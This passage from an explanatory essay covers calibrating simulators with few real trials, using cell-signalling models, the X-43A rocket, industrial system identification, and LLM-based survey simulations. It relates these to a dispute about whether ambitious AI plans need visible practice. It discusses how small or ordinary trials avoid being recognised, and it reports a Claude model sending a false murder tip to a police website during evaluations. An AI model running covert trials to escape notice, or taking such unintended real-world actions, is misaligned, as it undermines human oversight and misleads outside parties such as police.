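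The experiments had to complement each other, like the robot's nudges on adjacent sides of the box. When Apgar and colleagues instead picked the experiments that were most informative individually, 20 were not enough to determine all the parameters. Twenty random experiments also failed, and after the first few, random choices did about as well as the individually best ones. Eight simpler experiments, with changes to at most two proteins, determined 47 of the 48 parameters.

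In *Comment on "Sloppy models, parameter uncertainty, and the role of experimental design"*, Chachra, Transtrum and Sethna (2011) attributed part of the improvement to a greatly increased number of effective data points. Hagen, Apgar and colleagues (2011), in their *Reply to Comment*, maintained that the parameters were knowable in principle and that careful design greatly speeds up learning them. These positions are compatible because five experiments are very few trials but can still produce a lot of data, as the walking robot's single run did. In their own version of the five experiments, White and colleagues used 7,000 data points, over a hundred times as many as in the original fit.

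The 2010 calculation also had an unrealistic advantage, because the search program used the true parameters to choose each experiment. Hagen, White and Tidor (2013) removed this advantage in *Convergence in parameters and predictions using computational experimental design*. They first fitted the parameters to one ordinary experiment, then chose each later experiment using the latest estimates, many of which were badly wrong at first. After six more experiments, about two of the 48 parameters on average were wrong by more than 10%, and none by more than 30%. Predictions for untested conditions also became accurate. This supports the view of Memmel and colleagues that a rough idea of the parameters is usually enough to choose a good probe.

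Each of those experiments measured 32 chemicals at 100 time points, so the seven supplied 22,400 noisy measurements. The data were simulated with the same equations as the model that Hagen and colleagues fitted, so their result shows what a few experiments can do when the simulator leaves nothing out.

### When informative experiments make predictions worse

White and colleagues, including Transtrum, tested what happens when the simulator leaves something out. The growth-factor model uses a common shortcut called Michaelis-Menten kinetics, which describes an enzyme's effect on another molecule in one step. In a more detailed description, the two molecules first join, then either separate again or form the product. The researchers restored these steps and treated the resulting 70-parameter model as the real system.

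In one study, researchers used a different model to simulate the five experiments that Apgar and colleagues had chosen, then tried to fit the 48-parameter model to the results. If measurement noise had been the only source of error, the sum of squared errors, scaled by the noise, would have been about 7,000. For the best fits, it was usually above 100,000 and never below 96,000.

White and colleagues estimated that the model's typical error was 3.7 times the measurement noise. The parameter estimates still looked respectable, with uncertainties below 40%, although some parameters had initially been uncertain by a factor of a million. But when the researchers accounted for the model's error, the uncertainty of a typical prediction covered almost the whole range of possible results, and they concluded that the model had lost all predictive power.

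The puck example shows how extra data can make predictions worse. Suppose the player fits a single friction value, μ, to two shoves, at 2 and 4 metres per second. The best fit, about 0.247, misses the slow recording by 20 centimetres and the fast one by 5. It favours the fast shove because that shove carries 16 times as much Fisher information about μ. The formula predicted slow shots correctly before the fast shove was added to the data, and much less accurately afterwards.

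Fisher information measures only what a trial reveals about the parameters already in the simulator. A design program that searches for strong effects may choose extreme conditions, where causes missing from the simulator also have strong effects. In the detailed cell model, about 60 combinations of parameters changed the results of the five experiments by more than the measurement noise, so a model with only 48 parameters could not account for them all.

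White and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data on how intestinal cells survive radiation. A six-parameter model fit 19 experiments reasonably well and explained why a large dose followed by a small one had a different effect from the reverse order. The researchers then considered 21,870 possible experiments and chose nine new conditions that should have determined the parameters better. These and seven repeats brought the total to 35 experiments. The estimated model error rose from 0.76 to 2.0 times the measurement noise, and the refitted model could no longer predict the effect of dose order.

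Apgar's group could reasonably object that the new experiments revealed that the model was already wrong, which is a common purpose of experiments. The radiation experiments did suggest that repair involves several rates where the model had assumed one, but White and colleagues still did not know which mechanism to add. Someone who had to make a prediction at that point would have done better with the earlier fit, as long as the conditions were like those of the first 19 experiments.

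White and colleagues suggest that in such cases an engineer can instead look for experiments that depend on the same combinations of parameters as the prediction, and leave the other combinations uncertain. For the puck player, this means making the trial shove at close to the speed of the final shot. Such a trial may be less useful for other tasks, but it is less likely to require the simulator to match conditions that don't matter to the plan.

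Theory can sometimes show in advance which details are safe to omit. The ideal gas law ignores the random motion of individual molecules and still predicts pressure accurately over a wide range, because the fluctuations become negligible when there are enough molecules. An engineer working within those limits doesn't need a trial to check whether the fluctuations matter. But White and colleagues argue that in cell signalling there is often no clear boundary between important and unimportant details.

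Checking a model's parts separately may not be enough. White and colleagues chose the detailed model's parameters so that the shortcut would cause an error of at most 10% in any single reaction. The shortcut looked acceptable by the usual standard, but it failed when many reactions acted together.

### The first flight of the X-43A

Small errors also combined to cause an expensive failure at NASA. The X-43A was a small, uncrewed aircraft built to test an engine at several times the speed of sound. A modified Pegasus rocket had to accelerate it to that speed after a B-52 bomber released the pair in mid-air. On the first flight, in June 2001, the rocket went out of control soon after ignition, while passing through the speed of sound. Safety officers destroyed it before the X-43A could test its engine.

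NASA's investigation board concluded that the control system of the X-43A's rocket was inadequate for the trajectory because its designers had relied on inaccurate models, which overstated the safety margins. Some of the models came from earlier Pegasus rockets, which had started from a higher altitude, where the air is thinner. The X-43A's rocket started lower and met stronger aerodynamic forces as it accelerated, so the designers were extrapolating from flights with weaker forces.

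The board found errors in several models, including those of the airflow and of the machinery that moved the fins. No single error explained the accident. Investigators could reproduce it in simulation only when they accounted for all the errors and for uncertainty in the parameters. The board also criticised the original analysis for not varying the uncertain parameters enough. Wider variation might have revealed how thin the margins were, although varying the parameters of a faulty model may not reveal its faults.

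NASA ran further tests, improved the models and the control system, and released the next rocket at a higher altitude, closer to the conditions that Pegasus had already flown in. The second flight succeeded in March 2004 and the third in November of that year. Statistical work on calibration tends to overlook remedies like the higher release. Planners who can't extend a simulator to cover their plan can sometimes choose a plan that it already covers. The puck player could do the same by covering the 3 metres in two gentle shoves.

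The history partly supports each side of the dispute about AI plans. Experienced engineers with wind tunnels and data from a related rocket failed publicly at their first attempt, as the optimists would expect. But they succeeded on the next attempt, without a long series of visible practice flights. They had almost three years and the resources of a space agency to find out what had gone wrong.

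### What it costs to check

The easiest check uses the calibration data themselves. If the errors left after fitting are much larger than the measurement noise, the simulator probably leaves something out, as in the growth-factor experiments. A good fit is weaker evidence that the simulator is complete. Shin and colleagues obtained almost perfect fits with badly wrong parameters, and the sliding formula fits any number of slow shoves.

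Holding some trials out of the fit helps reveal a missing cause only if that cause affects them differently from the fitted trials. Suppose the player makes 100 slow shoves, fits the friction to 80 of them and tests the formula on the other 20. The formula will pass easily, because none of the 100 shoves can reveal an effect that appears only at higher speeds. *Physical AI* recommends tests at speeds, loads and contact points outside the fitting data, because they can distinguish wrong parameter values from missing causes.

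One such trial may be enough to expose a large fault. At 3 metres per second, the formula predicts a slide of 2.30 metres with an error of about 5 centimetres, but the puck stops at 2.06 metres. The difference is more than four times the expected error. At 2.6 metres per second, the difference is only 4 centimetres, and the player would probably put it down to measuring error. Since the player doesn't know where the friction changes, an accurate prediction just beyond the tested range is little evidence that the formula will hold much further out.

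Correcting the fault takes more trials than detecting it. The better formula has three unknowns: the friction at low speed, the friction at high speed, and the speed at which friction changes from one to the other. The player already has one slow shove and one fast shove, and needs another fast one at a different speed to determine all three. Checking the new formula takes a fourth shove. That makes four trials where one had seemed enough, and it assumes the player has guessed that friction changes in a single step.

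A richer recording can reduce this number. If a camera tracks the puck throughout a single shove at 4 metres per second, the player can see it lose speed at 2.9 metres per second squared at first, and at 2.0 after it slows to 2.5 metres per second. The recording contains both friction values and the puck speed at which friction changes from one to the other. It also makes the form of the missing cause fairly obvious, whereas a list of stopping distances does not.

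Showing that a plan works reliably takes many more trials than finding one large error. SimOpt's robot opened the drawer in all 20 trials after calibration, but a robot that fails 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of doing that. To rule out a failure rate of 5% with the same confidence, the engineers would need 59 successes in a row. A planner who accepts a moderate risk of failure can stop much earlier.

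Simulated trials can replace some of these real ones. *Physical AI* describes SureSim, which runs a few trials both in simulation and on the robot, then uses the difference to correct the results of many other simulated trials. Suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of 1,000 simulated trials. In 20 trials run both ways, it succeeds 18 times in simulation and 14 times in reality. The simulator appears to overstate success by 20 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 70%. In the reported tests, SureSim needed 20 to 25% fewer real trials than a purely physical evaluation of similar precision. The reduction is modest, and engineers have to measure the correction again whenever the policy or the conditions change.

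The most informative check takes place under the same conditions as the plan, which can bring it close to a rehearsal. The puck player can avoid this by shoving the puck at 3.43 metres per second in a direction well away from the mark, which covers the right speeds without revealing the target. This is harder if the important conditions occur only during the task, or if acting on the system may change it, as with people. The X-43A's engineers could test the fins and the airflow separately on the ground, but they had to fly the whole rocket to test it under the forces of that trajectory.

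## How small and ordinary a useful trial can be

An onlooker would notice a full-speed shove in another direction, even though it would not reveal the puck player's target. How noticeable a set of trials is depends mainly on how many there are, how forceful each one is, and how closely they resemble normal activity.

A trial can have some of these properties without the others. A van driver can learn how the brakes behave under a full load by stopping at a red light on a normal delivery, which is a strong but ordinary trial. Tapping a shop window very lightly once a minute all afternoon is gentle, but the taps are neither few nor ordinary.

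### Gentle trials need repeating

Suppose a caretaker wants to know how much a building warms up for each extra percentage point of heating power. A simple model of one trial is

y = θ·a + noise,

where a is the increase in power, y is the temperature rise an hour later, and θ is the unknown number of degrees per point. The noise comes from the weather and from people opening doors, and has a standard deviation σ. Dividing y by a gives an estimate of θ with an error of σ/a. Averaging N independent trials reduces the error to

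σ / (a√N).

If σ is 0.5 degrees, one 10-point increase gives θ to within 0.05 degrees per point. A 1-point increase gives it only to within 0.5, so the caretaker needs 100 such trials to match the 10-point trial. They take more than four days instead of an hour, and the increases add up to 100 points instead of 10.

Repetition also can't remove an error that is the same every time. Suppose the caretaker always runs the trial in the late morning, when the sun adds 0.3 degrees. This shifts the estimate of θ by 0.03 in the strong trial but by 0.3 in the gentle ones, however many there are. If the true θ is 0.2, the gentle trials give an error larger than θ itself.

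The same trade-off holds for more complicated systems. Hjalmarsson (2009) gives a relation for models of how a system responds to slow and fast changes in its input. For a test signal that is equally strong at all frequencies, it becomes

N · P · V = n · σ²,

where N is the number of samples, P is the power of the signal, V is the average variance of the estimated response, and n is the number of parameters describing that response. Power is proportional to the square of the signal's size, so a signal one tenth as strong again needs 100 times as many samples. The relation also makes accuracy at every frequency more expensive as the number of parameters grows.

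Searches for informative trials tend to select strong ones. In SPI-Active, a calibration method for a four-legged robot, the designed commands made the robot move faster and use more high-torque gaits such as pronking, in which it jumps off all four feet at once. Sobanbabu and colleagues say these movements excited the robot's dynamics more fully. Outside robotics, *Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination* (2025) examines a model of a growing cell population in which the experimenter can change how fast the cells multiply. A larger change always made the parameters easier to identify.

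However, N is the number of measurements, and a single trial can contain thousands. A gentle test may therefore be one long run, so the tester can choose between a short, strong disturbance and a long, weak one.

### The smallest test that is good enough

In *Least costly identification experiment for control*, Bombois, Scorletti and colleagues (2006) fix the accuracy that the model's purpose requires, then look for the least demanding test that achieves it. Engineers often do the reverse: they limit the test's strength, then look for the most accurate model they can get.

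In their case, the purpose is to replace an unsatisfactory controller on a system that is already running. The method has three steps:

1. The engineer specifies how well the new controller must perform.
2. A program works out how far the real system could differ from the estimated model before the new controller fell below that standard.
3. The program searches for the cheapest test that would leave the remaining uncertainty within those limits.

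The cost can be the length of the test, the disturbance it causes, or both. The paper measures disturbance as

J = α₁ · (extra variance in the output) + α₂ · (extra variance in the control signal),

where the engineer chooses the weights α₁ and α₂. In a factory, extra variance in the output usually means a less consistent product.

The information from such a test has two sources:

information = N × (information per sample from the test signal + information per sample from natural disturbances).

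If the second term provides some information about every parameter, the engineer can leave out the test signal and record normal operation for longer. Bombois and colleagues call this costless identification. In a simulated example with six unknown parameters, 4,901 samples of normal operation were enough to design a satisfactory controller. Shorter records, of 500 to 4,500 samples, required a test signal as well. A signal designed by their method caused between a third and a half as much disturbance as a purely random signal that met the same requirement.

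The time needed to collect 4,901 samples depends on the system. At four readings a minute it takes about 20 hours, but at one reading a day it takes more than 13 years. Waiting can also do more harm than good if the existing controller works very badly in the meantime.

The example also involved some deliberate testing. To calculate how many samples they needed, the researchers used a rough model from an earlier test of 500 samples. When they allowed for errors in that model, the recommended number rose to 5,897. They also assumed that the equations could represent the real system exactly, so the calculation doesn't account for any cause the equations leave out.

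Process engineers call a test with a similar aim "plant-friendly". *A Novel Approach to Plant-Friendly Multivariable Identification of Highly Interactive Systems* (Lee, Rivera and Mittelmann, 2003) says that a plant-friendly signal should be as short as possible, avoid pushing valves and other equipment to their limits or moving them too far at once, and disturb the product as little as possible. The caretaker's formula shows why these demands conflict.

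Choosing a different signal shape can ease the conflict a little. Engineers compare shapes by their crest factor, which is the signal's peak divided by its typical (root-mean-square) size. A sine wave has a crest factor of about 1.4 because it is below its peak most of the time, while a square wave is always at its highest or lowest value and has a crest factor of 1. For the same peak, the square wave delivers twice the power of the sine wave, so it needs half as many samples by the caretaker's formula.

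Knowing where the system is sensitive helps more. Lee and colleagues designed signals for a simulated distillation column, which separates liquids by boiling them. Some combinations of control moves changed the column's products a great deal and others hardly at all. If a signal gives every combination equal strength, the engineer learns a lot about the strong effects, but noise hides the weak ones. The researchers therefore made the signal stronger for the combinations with weak effects. In a test where the noise had about three times the power of the column's response, this signal produced more effective models than a standard one.

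That design also required a model of the column beforehand, and Lee and colleagues call such prior knowledge critical. So the gentlest useful tests tend to come late, when the tester already has a fair model and needs to refine it, because without a model the tester would not know which small movements were worth making.

### Learning from normal operation

The most ordinary trial is routine operation, in which the learner only reads the records. Many systems produce large amounts of such data, but controllers often remove the variation that would make it useful.

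Suppose a thermostat runs the caretaker's building. On cold days it raises the heating power, but the building still ends up slightly cooler than usual. The records therefore show high heating power alongside low temperatures, and a careless analyst could conclude that heating cools the building. If the thermostat follows the rule u = −k·x, where x is the temperature's deviation from the target and u is the change in heating, then x = −u/k. With k = 0.8, each unit of heating appears to lower the temperature by 1.25 units, but that figure comes from the thermostat's rule, not from how the building responds to heat.

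Goodwin, Aguero and colleagues (2008) describe this problem in a continuous caster, a machine that turns molten metal into solid slabs. Their estimates were strongly biased towards the negative inverse of the controller, the −1/k of the thermostat example. In a later experiment they added a test signal at a few frequencies, where it stood out reasonably well from the disturbances.

A more careful analyst would use the order of events. Let the temperature deviation an hour later be

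x′ = a·x + b·u + noise,

where a is the share of a deviation that persists and b is the effect of the heating. Substituting the thermostat's rule gives

x′ = (a − b·k)·x + noise.

The records determine only the combination a − b·k. When k = 0.8, a building with a = 0.9 and b = 0.5 and one with a = 0.7 and b = 0.25 both give 0.5, so they behave identically and even a century of records could not distinguish them.

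A small change in the routine would distinguish the two buildings. If someone sets k to 0.4, the first building gives 0.7 and the second gives 0.6. A more complicated thermostat would work too. If it also reacted to the previous hour's temperature, the strength of that reaction would appear in the records multiplied by b, and the analyst could work out both numbers. Bombois and colleagues prove conditions on how complex a controller must be before normal operation alone can identify a model.

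Meeting those conditions guarantees success only with enough data, and routine records are often poor. Durand Solis (2025) notes that they tend to be short and vary little, because operating limits restrict the system and feedback suppresses its movements. Engineers who have tried to fit even very simple models to records with a constant target report that the results are rarely useful.

Useful variation can be rare in a plant's operating records. One chemical plant recorded 195 control loops, each holding a flow, level, pressure, temperature or density at its target, four times a minute for 37 months. Engineers wrote a program to find stretches in which an operator had changed a target or moved a control by hand and the system had clearly responded. The program selected about 1.45% of the data. Some of that came from deliberate tests by the plant's engineers, so the share from routine operation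 was even lower.

The program selected 1.45% of three years of data, which averages about two weeks per loop, or some 85,000 readings. That would be plenty for many purposes, but the selections were not spread evenly. The program found many stretches in the flow loops, because operators often changed their targets, while most loops spent most of their time in a steady state. A learner that needed to understand one particular loop might therefore have had weeks of good data or none.

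The program rejected one stretch of data from a temperature loop even though the temperature varied considerably. An outside disturbance had caused the variation while the control setting hardly changed, so the data contained no clear evidence of what the control did.

Natural variation is enough when the input changes independently of other influences on the output, the change is large compared with the noise, and conditions are like those in which the plan will be used. Many buildings meet the first two requirements every day. If the heating rises by 40 points each morning after a cool night, data from one morning can be used to estimate θ to within 0.0125 degrees per point, four times as precisely as the caretaker's deliberate 10-point trial. A robot's ordinary movements can be similarly informative, as they were for the motor that Kovalev and colleagues modelled.

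A data set may also suit one application and not another, as Rojas, Martensson and Hjalmarsson (2011) point out. Records of a heating system held at several steady settings could show how warm the building eventually gets at each one, but not how quickly it gets there. That would be enough to estimate a fuel bill but not to decide when to switch the heating on.

### What gentle trials miss

The caretaker's formula assumes that the effect of a push is proportional to its size. Many systems behave differently when pushed hard, and for those, repeating a small push is a poor substitute for a large one.

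The extreme case is a threshold. Suppose a safety valve opens at a pressure of 10 bar. Tests at up to 8 bar show only that it opens somewhere above 8, and a thousand more such tests would add nothing. To find the opening pressure, the tester has to go higher or look it up in the manual.

Saturation is more gradual. Sobanbabu and colleagues modelled the tendency of real motors to fall short at high torque (turning force) with the curve

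delivered = κ · tanh(requested / κ),

where κ is the most the motor can deliver. If κ is 20 newton-metres, a request for 2 produces 1.99, which is almost perfect. A request for 20 produces 15.2, and one for 40 produces only 19.3. In a gentle test, the motor looks as though it has no limit at all.

When an effect is proportional to the strength of the probe, a probe one tenth as strong needs 100 times as many repetitions for the same precision. Estimating κ from torque requests of 2 instead of 20, with the same measurement noise, would take about 270,000 times as many, because the shortfall shrinks much faster than the request does.

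Leaving out such a curve can ruin a plan for vigorous movement. On the real robot, policies trained with a separate curve for each type of motor had 0.55 times the forward-jump error of policies trained with ideal motors. A simpler correction multiplied every requested torque by the same constant, which cannot be right for both gentle and violent movements, and it raised the error to 1.30 times the ideal-motor value.

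A few trials, whether gentle or forceful, also tend to miss rare events. If a machine jams once in 1,000 uses, 100 trials have a 90% chance of showing no jam. A tester would need about 3,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Routine records have an advantage over probes here, because years of ordinary use may already include several jams.

Effects of scale are harder to find in either kind of data. Suppose a chemical reaction releases heat, and a small flask loses it easily through the glass. A vessel ten times as wide and tall holds 1,000 times as much liquid but has only 100 times the surface, so each square centimetre has to carry away ten times as much heat. The small batch may stay cool while the large one boils. Someone who knows this rule can measure the heat from the flask and calculate how much heat the larger vessel would have to lose.

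These limits matter to the dispute about AI plans because an ambitious plan usually pushes something well outside its normal operation. Small probes and routine records are then least informative about the conditions the plan depends on, unless theory, a manual or someone else's experience supplies the missing information.

### Leaving a trace and being recognised

Discussions of visible practice often confuse whether a trial leaves a trace with whether anyone recognises what it means. A building's control system may record every change in heating power, so even a 1-point trial leaves a trace. But people will recognise it as a test only if they look at the record and have a reason to wonder about it. A strong trial can also go unrecognised when people have an ordinary explanation for it, as they would for the van braking at a red light.

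Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), one model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website in July. The model was performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages and was not trying to calibrate anything. The tip stayed in the site's records, listed as spam, but the police did not know to look for it until Anthropic told them more than two months later.

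A trial that nobody noticed at the time can also become evidence much later, if someone has kept the record and thinks to search it. When the engineers searched the chemical plant's three years of records, their program found every stretch where they knew colleagues had run identification tests, along with many others. The search took less than three hours on a standard desktop computer. People could use such a search to stop a plan that still needs several more attempts, but if the first attempt succeeds, they can only use it to explain what happened.

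## Calibrating models of people and institutions

Engineers know most of the equations that describe pucks, robots and chemical plants, and these systems do not change their behaviour because someone is studying them. Many ambitious plans also depend on people, who might buy a product, refuse an order or call the police. A planner can try to simulate people too and calibrate the simulation with a few real trials, which works well for some social quantities and badly for others.

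### How people differ from machines

The sliding formula holds for any puck on a uniform table, but social scientists have no agreed formula for how a town responds to a leaflet. A planner therefore has to guess the model's structure as well as its parameters, and some model discrepancy is almost certain.

People also influence each other, so a small mistake about one person can change the prediction for everyone. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter described a crowd of 100 people in which one will riot without encouragement, another will join once one person is rioting, a third once two people are, and so on up to someone who waits for 99. The whole crowd ends up rioting. If the second person instead waits for two rioters, the first person riots alone. A survey of 20 members of the crowd would have only a one-in-five chance of including that second person. Granovetter's crowd is a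 small agent-based model, which simulates what a group does from rules for each individual.

Social trials are also hard to repeat. After people in a town have read a leaflet, researchers can't return them to their earlier state the way a player can put a puck back and shove it again. Researchers deal with this by running randomized trials, in which they divide people into two groups by chance, treat one group and compare the groups' average outcomes. Because people vary so much, the groups often have to be large. Suppose a leaflet raises support for a proposal from 50% to 52%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that change, a researcher needs about 9,800 people in each group.

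### When people respond to the plan

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas pointed out that predicting the effects of a new policy from past data can fail, because people made the choices in that data under the old policy and may choose differently under the new one. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

Suppose unemployment in some country follows

u = 5 − 0.5 · (π − πᵉ),

where u is the unemployment rate, π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expect, all in per cent. People have long expected 2%. The records therefore show unemployment of 5% in years with 2% inflation and 4% in years with 4% inflation. An economist who fits a line to these records would predict that a steady 6% inflation will bring unemployment down to 3%. That may happen for a while. But once people expect 6%, and set wages and prices accordingly, unemployment returns to 5%.

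More years of the same records would not have helped, because expectations never changed in them. The economist needed a model that included expectations and some evidence about how people form them.

A small sample of an opponent's habits may be good enough to use once, but the opponent may then adapt deliberately. Suppose a goalkeeper has dived left at eight of the last ten penalties. A striker who knows this can aim right and will probably score. If the striker keeps doing it, the goalkeeper will notice, and the ten observations will no longer be a useful guide.

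### An energy-saving letter at 111 sites

Even when nobody is resisting, results from a few places can mislead. The company Opower mails households a letter that compares their energy use with their neighbours' and suggests ways to save. By February 2013, 58 American electric utilities had started 111 randomized trials of the letter, covering 8.6 million households. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, used these trials to check how well the early ones predicted the later ones.

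This should have been fairly easy to predict, because the letter was much the same everywhere and the first ten trials covered about 508,000 households in different parts of the country. In those trials, the letter reduced electricity use by an average of 1.71% in the first year, but at the next 101 sites the average was 1.26%.

Allcott also tried adjusting the forecast for differences between the households, such as the size of their homes and whether they had electric heating. Two standard methods gave forecasts 0.41 and 0.66 percentage points too high. The second forecast was less accurate than the plain average of the first ten sites. Homes with electric heating save more in response to the letter, and the later sites had more of these homes, so the adjustment raised the forecast. But other differences made the letter less effective there. Across the 101 sites, the predicted effects were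 uncorrelated with the actual ones.

The early results were a poor guide to the average site because the early sites were unusual in ways the household data did not capture. Utilities in richer and more environmentally minded areas tended to sign up first, and their customers responded more strongly. Many utilities also began with their heaviest users, which made business sense because those users had more to cut, and added other customers later.

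Effects across the 111 sites had a standard deviation of 0.45 percentage points. The average of ten randomly chosen sites would therefore typically have been off by about 0.14 points, but the actual gap was about three times that. Adding more households at the same ten sites would not have closed the gap, just as more slow shoves would not reveal the friction on a fast puck.

The early trials got the direction and rough size of the effect right. The letter reduced electricity use at every site, by 0.5% to 2.6%. Allcott also found that trials at other sites predicted a site's effect better than non-experimental comparisons at the site itself, such as comparing electricity use before and after the letters. The first ten sites, or even fewer, were enough to show that the letter saves electricity, but using them to estimate the savings from a national programme would have overstated those savings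 by $560 million to $920 million a year.

### Contract teachers in Kenya

Opower's letter stayed the same while the places changed. In Kenya, a teaching programme lost its effect when a different organisation ran it.

Trials in several countries had found that hiring extra teachers on short contracts improved test scores at low cost. When Kenya's government decided to do this nationwide, *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) tested the programme in 192 schools. The charity World Vision managed an extra teacher at each of 64 schools, the government managed one at each of another 64 on the same contract terms, and the remaining 64 got none. The charity's teachers raised test scores by about 0.18 standard deviations. The effect of the government's teachers was indistinguishable from zero.

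The contracts were meant to motivate teachers with the hope of renewal if they did well. But the government was also hiring 18,000 contract teachers across the country, and the teachers' union demanded permanent jobs for them. J-PAL's summary of the trial, *The Effect of a Contract Teacher Program Scale-up on Student Learning*, reports that teachers in the government's group were less likely to believe that their contracts depended on performance. They were in class 63% of the time, compared with 73% for the charity's teachers, and they were paid later. Bold and colleagues call their findings about the causes tentative.

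A charity's pilot in a few dozen schools could not have shown how the union would respond to 18,000 new teachers, however precisely it measured test scores. The researchers still detected the problem by using 64 government schools, because they suspected the government's involvement might matter and included it in the trial. But the ministry had hired the 18,000 teachers a year before the trial ended.

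### Epidemics that look the same at first

Early data can also fit several models equally well. In the standard model of an epidemic, each infected person at first infects β others per day, and infected people recover at a rate γ, so the average infection lasts 1/γ days. While almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows in proportion to

e^((β − γ)t),

where t is the time in days. Early case counts therefore determine only the difference β − γ, just as slow pushes on a box determine only its friction times its weight. The two epidemics in the table have the same early growth, with cases doubling about every three and a half days.

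| | Epidemic A | Epidemic B |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of infection | 5 days | 10 days |
| β, new infections per infected person per day | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| β − γ | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Share of people eventually infected | 80% | 94% |
| Early growth if people halve their contacts | None | Cases double every 14 days |

Halving contacts would stop epidemic A from growing but only slow epidemic B. A government could not tell which one it faces from more days of early case counts, but doctors could find out by following a few dozen patients to see how long they remain infectious.

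Case counts also leave the size of the epidemic uncertain. Suppose a city of a million people has counted 1,000 cases of epidemic A. If its clinics detect half of all infections, about 2,000 people have had the disease, and the final case count will be around 400,000. If they detect one in twenty, 20,000 people have had it, and the final case count will be about 40,000. Accurate blood tests on just 1,000 randomly chosen residents can distinguish these cases, because they would be expected to find about 2 past infections in the first and 20 in the second.

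These forecasts assume that people keep meeting each other at the same rate. Many will stay at home as deaths rise, and some may also do so because of a frightening forecast. Case counts from before people became alarmed contain no information about how strongly they will react to the deaths or the forecast.

### Correcting simulated people with real answers

Researchers can now simulate people by describing a person to a language model and asking it to answer as that person would. The average of the simulated answers is often wrong, but researchers can correct much of the error with answers from a small sample of real people.

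The correction works like SureSim's for robots. Suppose a model predicts that 70% of a town's residents support a new bus lane. A researcher then asks 100 of them, and 50 support it, though the model had predicted 68. The corrected estimate for the town is therefore 18 points lower, at 52%. The general formula is

estimate = λ · (average simulated answer) + average of (real answer − λ · simulated answer),

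where the first average covers the whole town and the second covers the people in the sample. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much the simulation counts. If λ is 0, the result is an ordinary survey.

Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tried this on three survey questions, about diet, living standards and the US Supreme Court. Without correction, the average error of their four simulation methods ranged from 35% to 86% of the true value. With 100 real answers and a well-chosen λ, it fell to between 3% and 5%. When they divided 1,000 real answers between training the model and correcting its results, the error was smallest with 200 used for training.

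But the researcher in the bus-lane example could have asked the 100 residents and ignored the simulation. The simulation is useful only if it makes the estimate more precise, which depends on how well it predicts which residents will say yes. If ρ is the correlation between simulated and real answers from the same people, the simulation can reduce the variance of the estimate by at most a fraction ρ². With a correlation of 0.9, 100 real answers combined with the simulation could give an estimate as precise as one from up to 526 real answers alone, compared with at most 104 if the correlation is 0.2.

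In practice, the correlations are usually low. In Krsteski and colleagues' best case, 100 real answers became as informative as about 114, and the gain shrank as they collected more. In *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) developed a way to estimate how many real respondents a model can stand in for. They found that some models simulate people more faithfully than others, and that faithfulness also varies by topic.

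Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, measured how the models' error falls as the number of real people rises. Six models estimated how much Democrats and Republicans exaggerate the other side's hostility towards them. The true exaggeration averaged 30 points across four measures. The table shows the average error in points for four of the models.

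| Real people used | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4.1-mini | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.5 | 46.6 | 75.5 | 39.9 |
| 25 | 14.5 | 15.0 | 18.2 | 31.8 |
| 100 | 7.7 | 7.9 | 10.6 | 29.8 |
| 500 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 6.6 | 29.5 |

Calibrating with real answers from 25 people removed nearly half of GPT-5.4's error and more than two-thirds of GPT-4.1-mini's. The two models then had almost equal errors, although GPT-4.1-mini's had been much larger at the start. Llama 3.1 8B also improved greatly, even though its predictions had almost no correlation with individual people's answers. Most of the improvement evidently came from the real answers. The errors of the two GPT models also fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of people, as they would in an ordinary survey.

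Llama 4 Scout improved much less. Wang and colleagues had learned the correction from one group of Americans and applied it to simulated answers for another, and this model's errors probably differed between the groups.

At best, the simulations reduced the variance by about 7%. Wang and colleagues found a similar limit in 12 psychological experiments, using simulated versions of people who had each answered more than 500 questions. In one experiment, the simulation reproduced the average effect fairly well but could not predict which individuals would score above or below their group's average. The simulated people could not make up for a 10% shortfall in the number of participants a study needed.

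### What an interview adds

A planner may care about one particular person, such as an official who must approve the plan. A population survey is little help then, but a conversation with that person may be useful.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. They then gave each transcript to a language model and had it predict that person's answers to other questions. The work became known for a figure of 85%, which *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains is the model's accuracy as a share of the accuracy with which people repeated their own answers two weeks later. The figure was about 70% when the model knew only demographic facts such as age and gender. Park and colleagues have since repeated the test with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

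| Information about the person | Survey answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| A random fifth of the interview | 67.1% |
| The whole interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers, two weeks apart | 79.5% |

Demographic facts added little, since guessing the most common answer to every question would have been right 59.3% of the time. A fifth of the interview, equivalent to about 24 minutes, provided three-quarters of the full interview's gain.

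The interviews did not improve predictions of what people did in economic games with real money. The average error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.28 with the interviews and 0.27 with demographic facts alone. The model predicted that people would maximise their earnings more than they did, and adding the interviews did not correct this.

Other researchers have found almost no gain in accuracy from personal data. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), simulations using people's detailed survey answers had an accuracy of 0.748, compared with 0.746 for simulations using only demographic facts. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports an accuracy of 0.757 with 500 of a person's own answers and 0.765 without them.

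These results may differ from Park and colleagues' because the models had to predict different things. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews directly answered about a tenth of the survey questions and gave some basis for inferring another four-tenths. The questions in *Funhouse Mirrors* were further removed from the personal data. An interview, like a push on a box, gives information only about the things that affect its result. Someone who wants to know whether an official will approve a permit would learn more from a few questions about earlier permits than from the official's life story.

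### From one game to many

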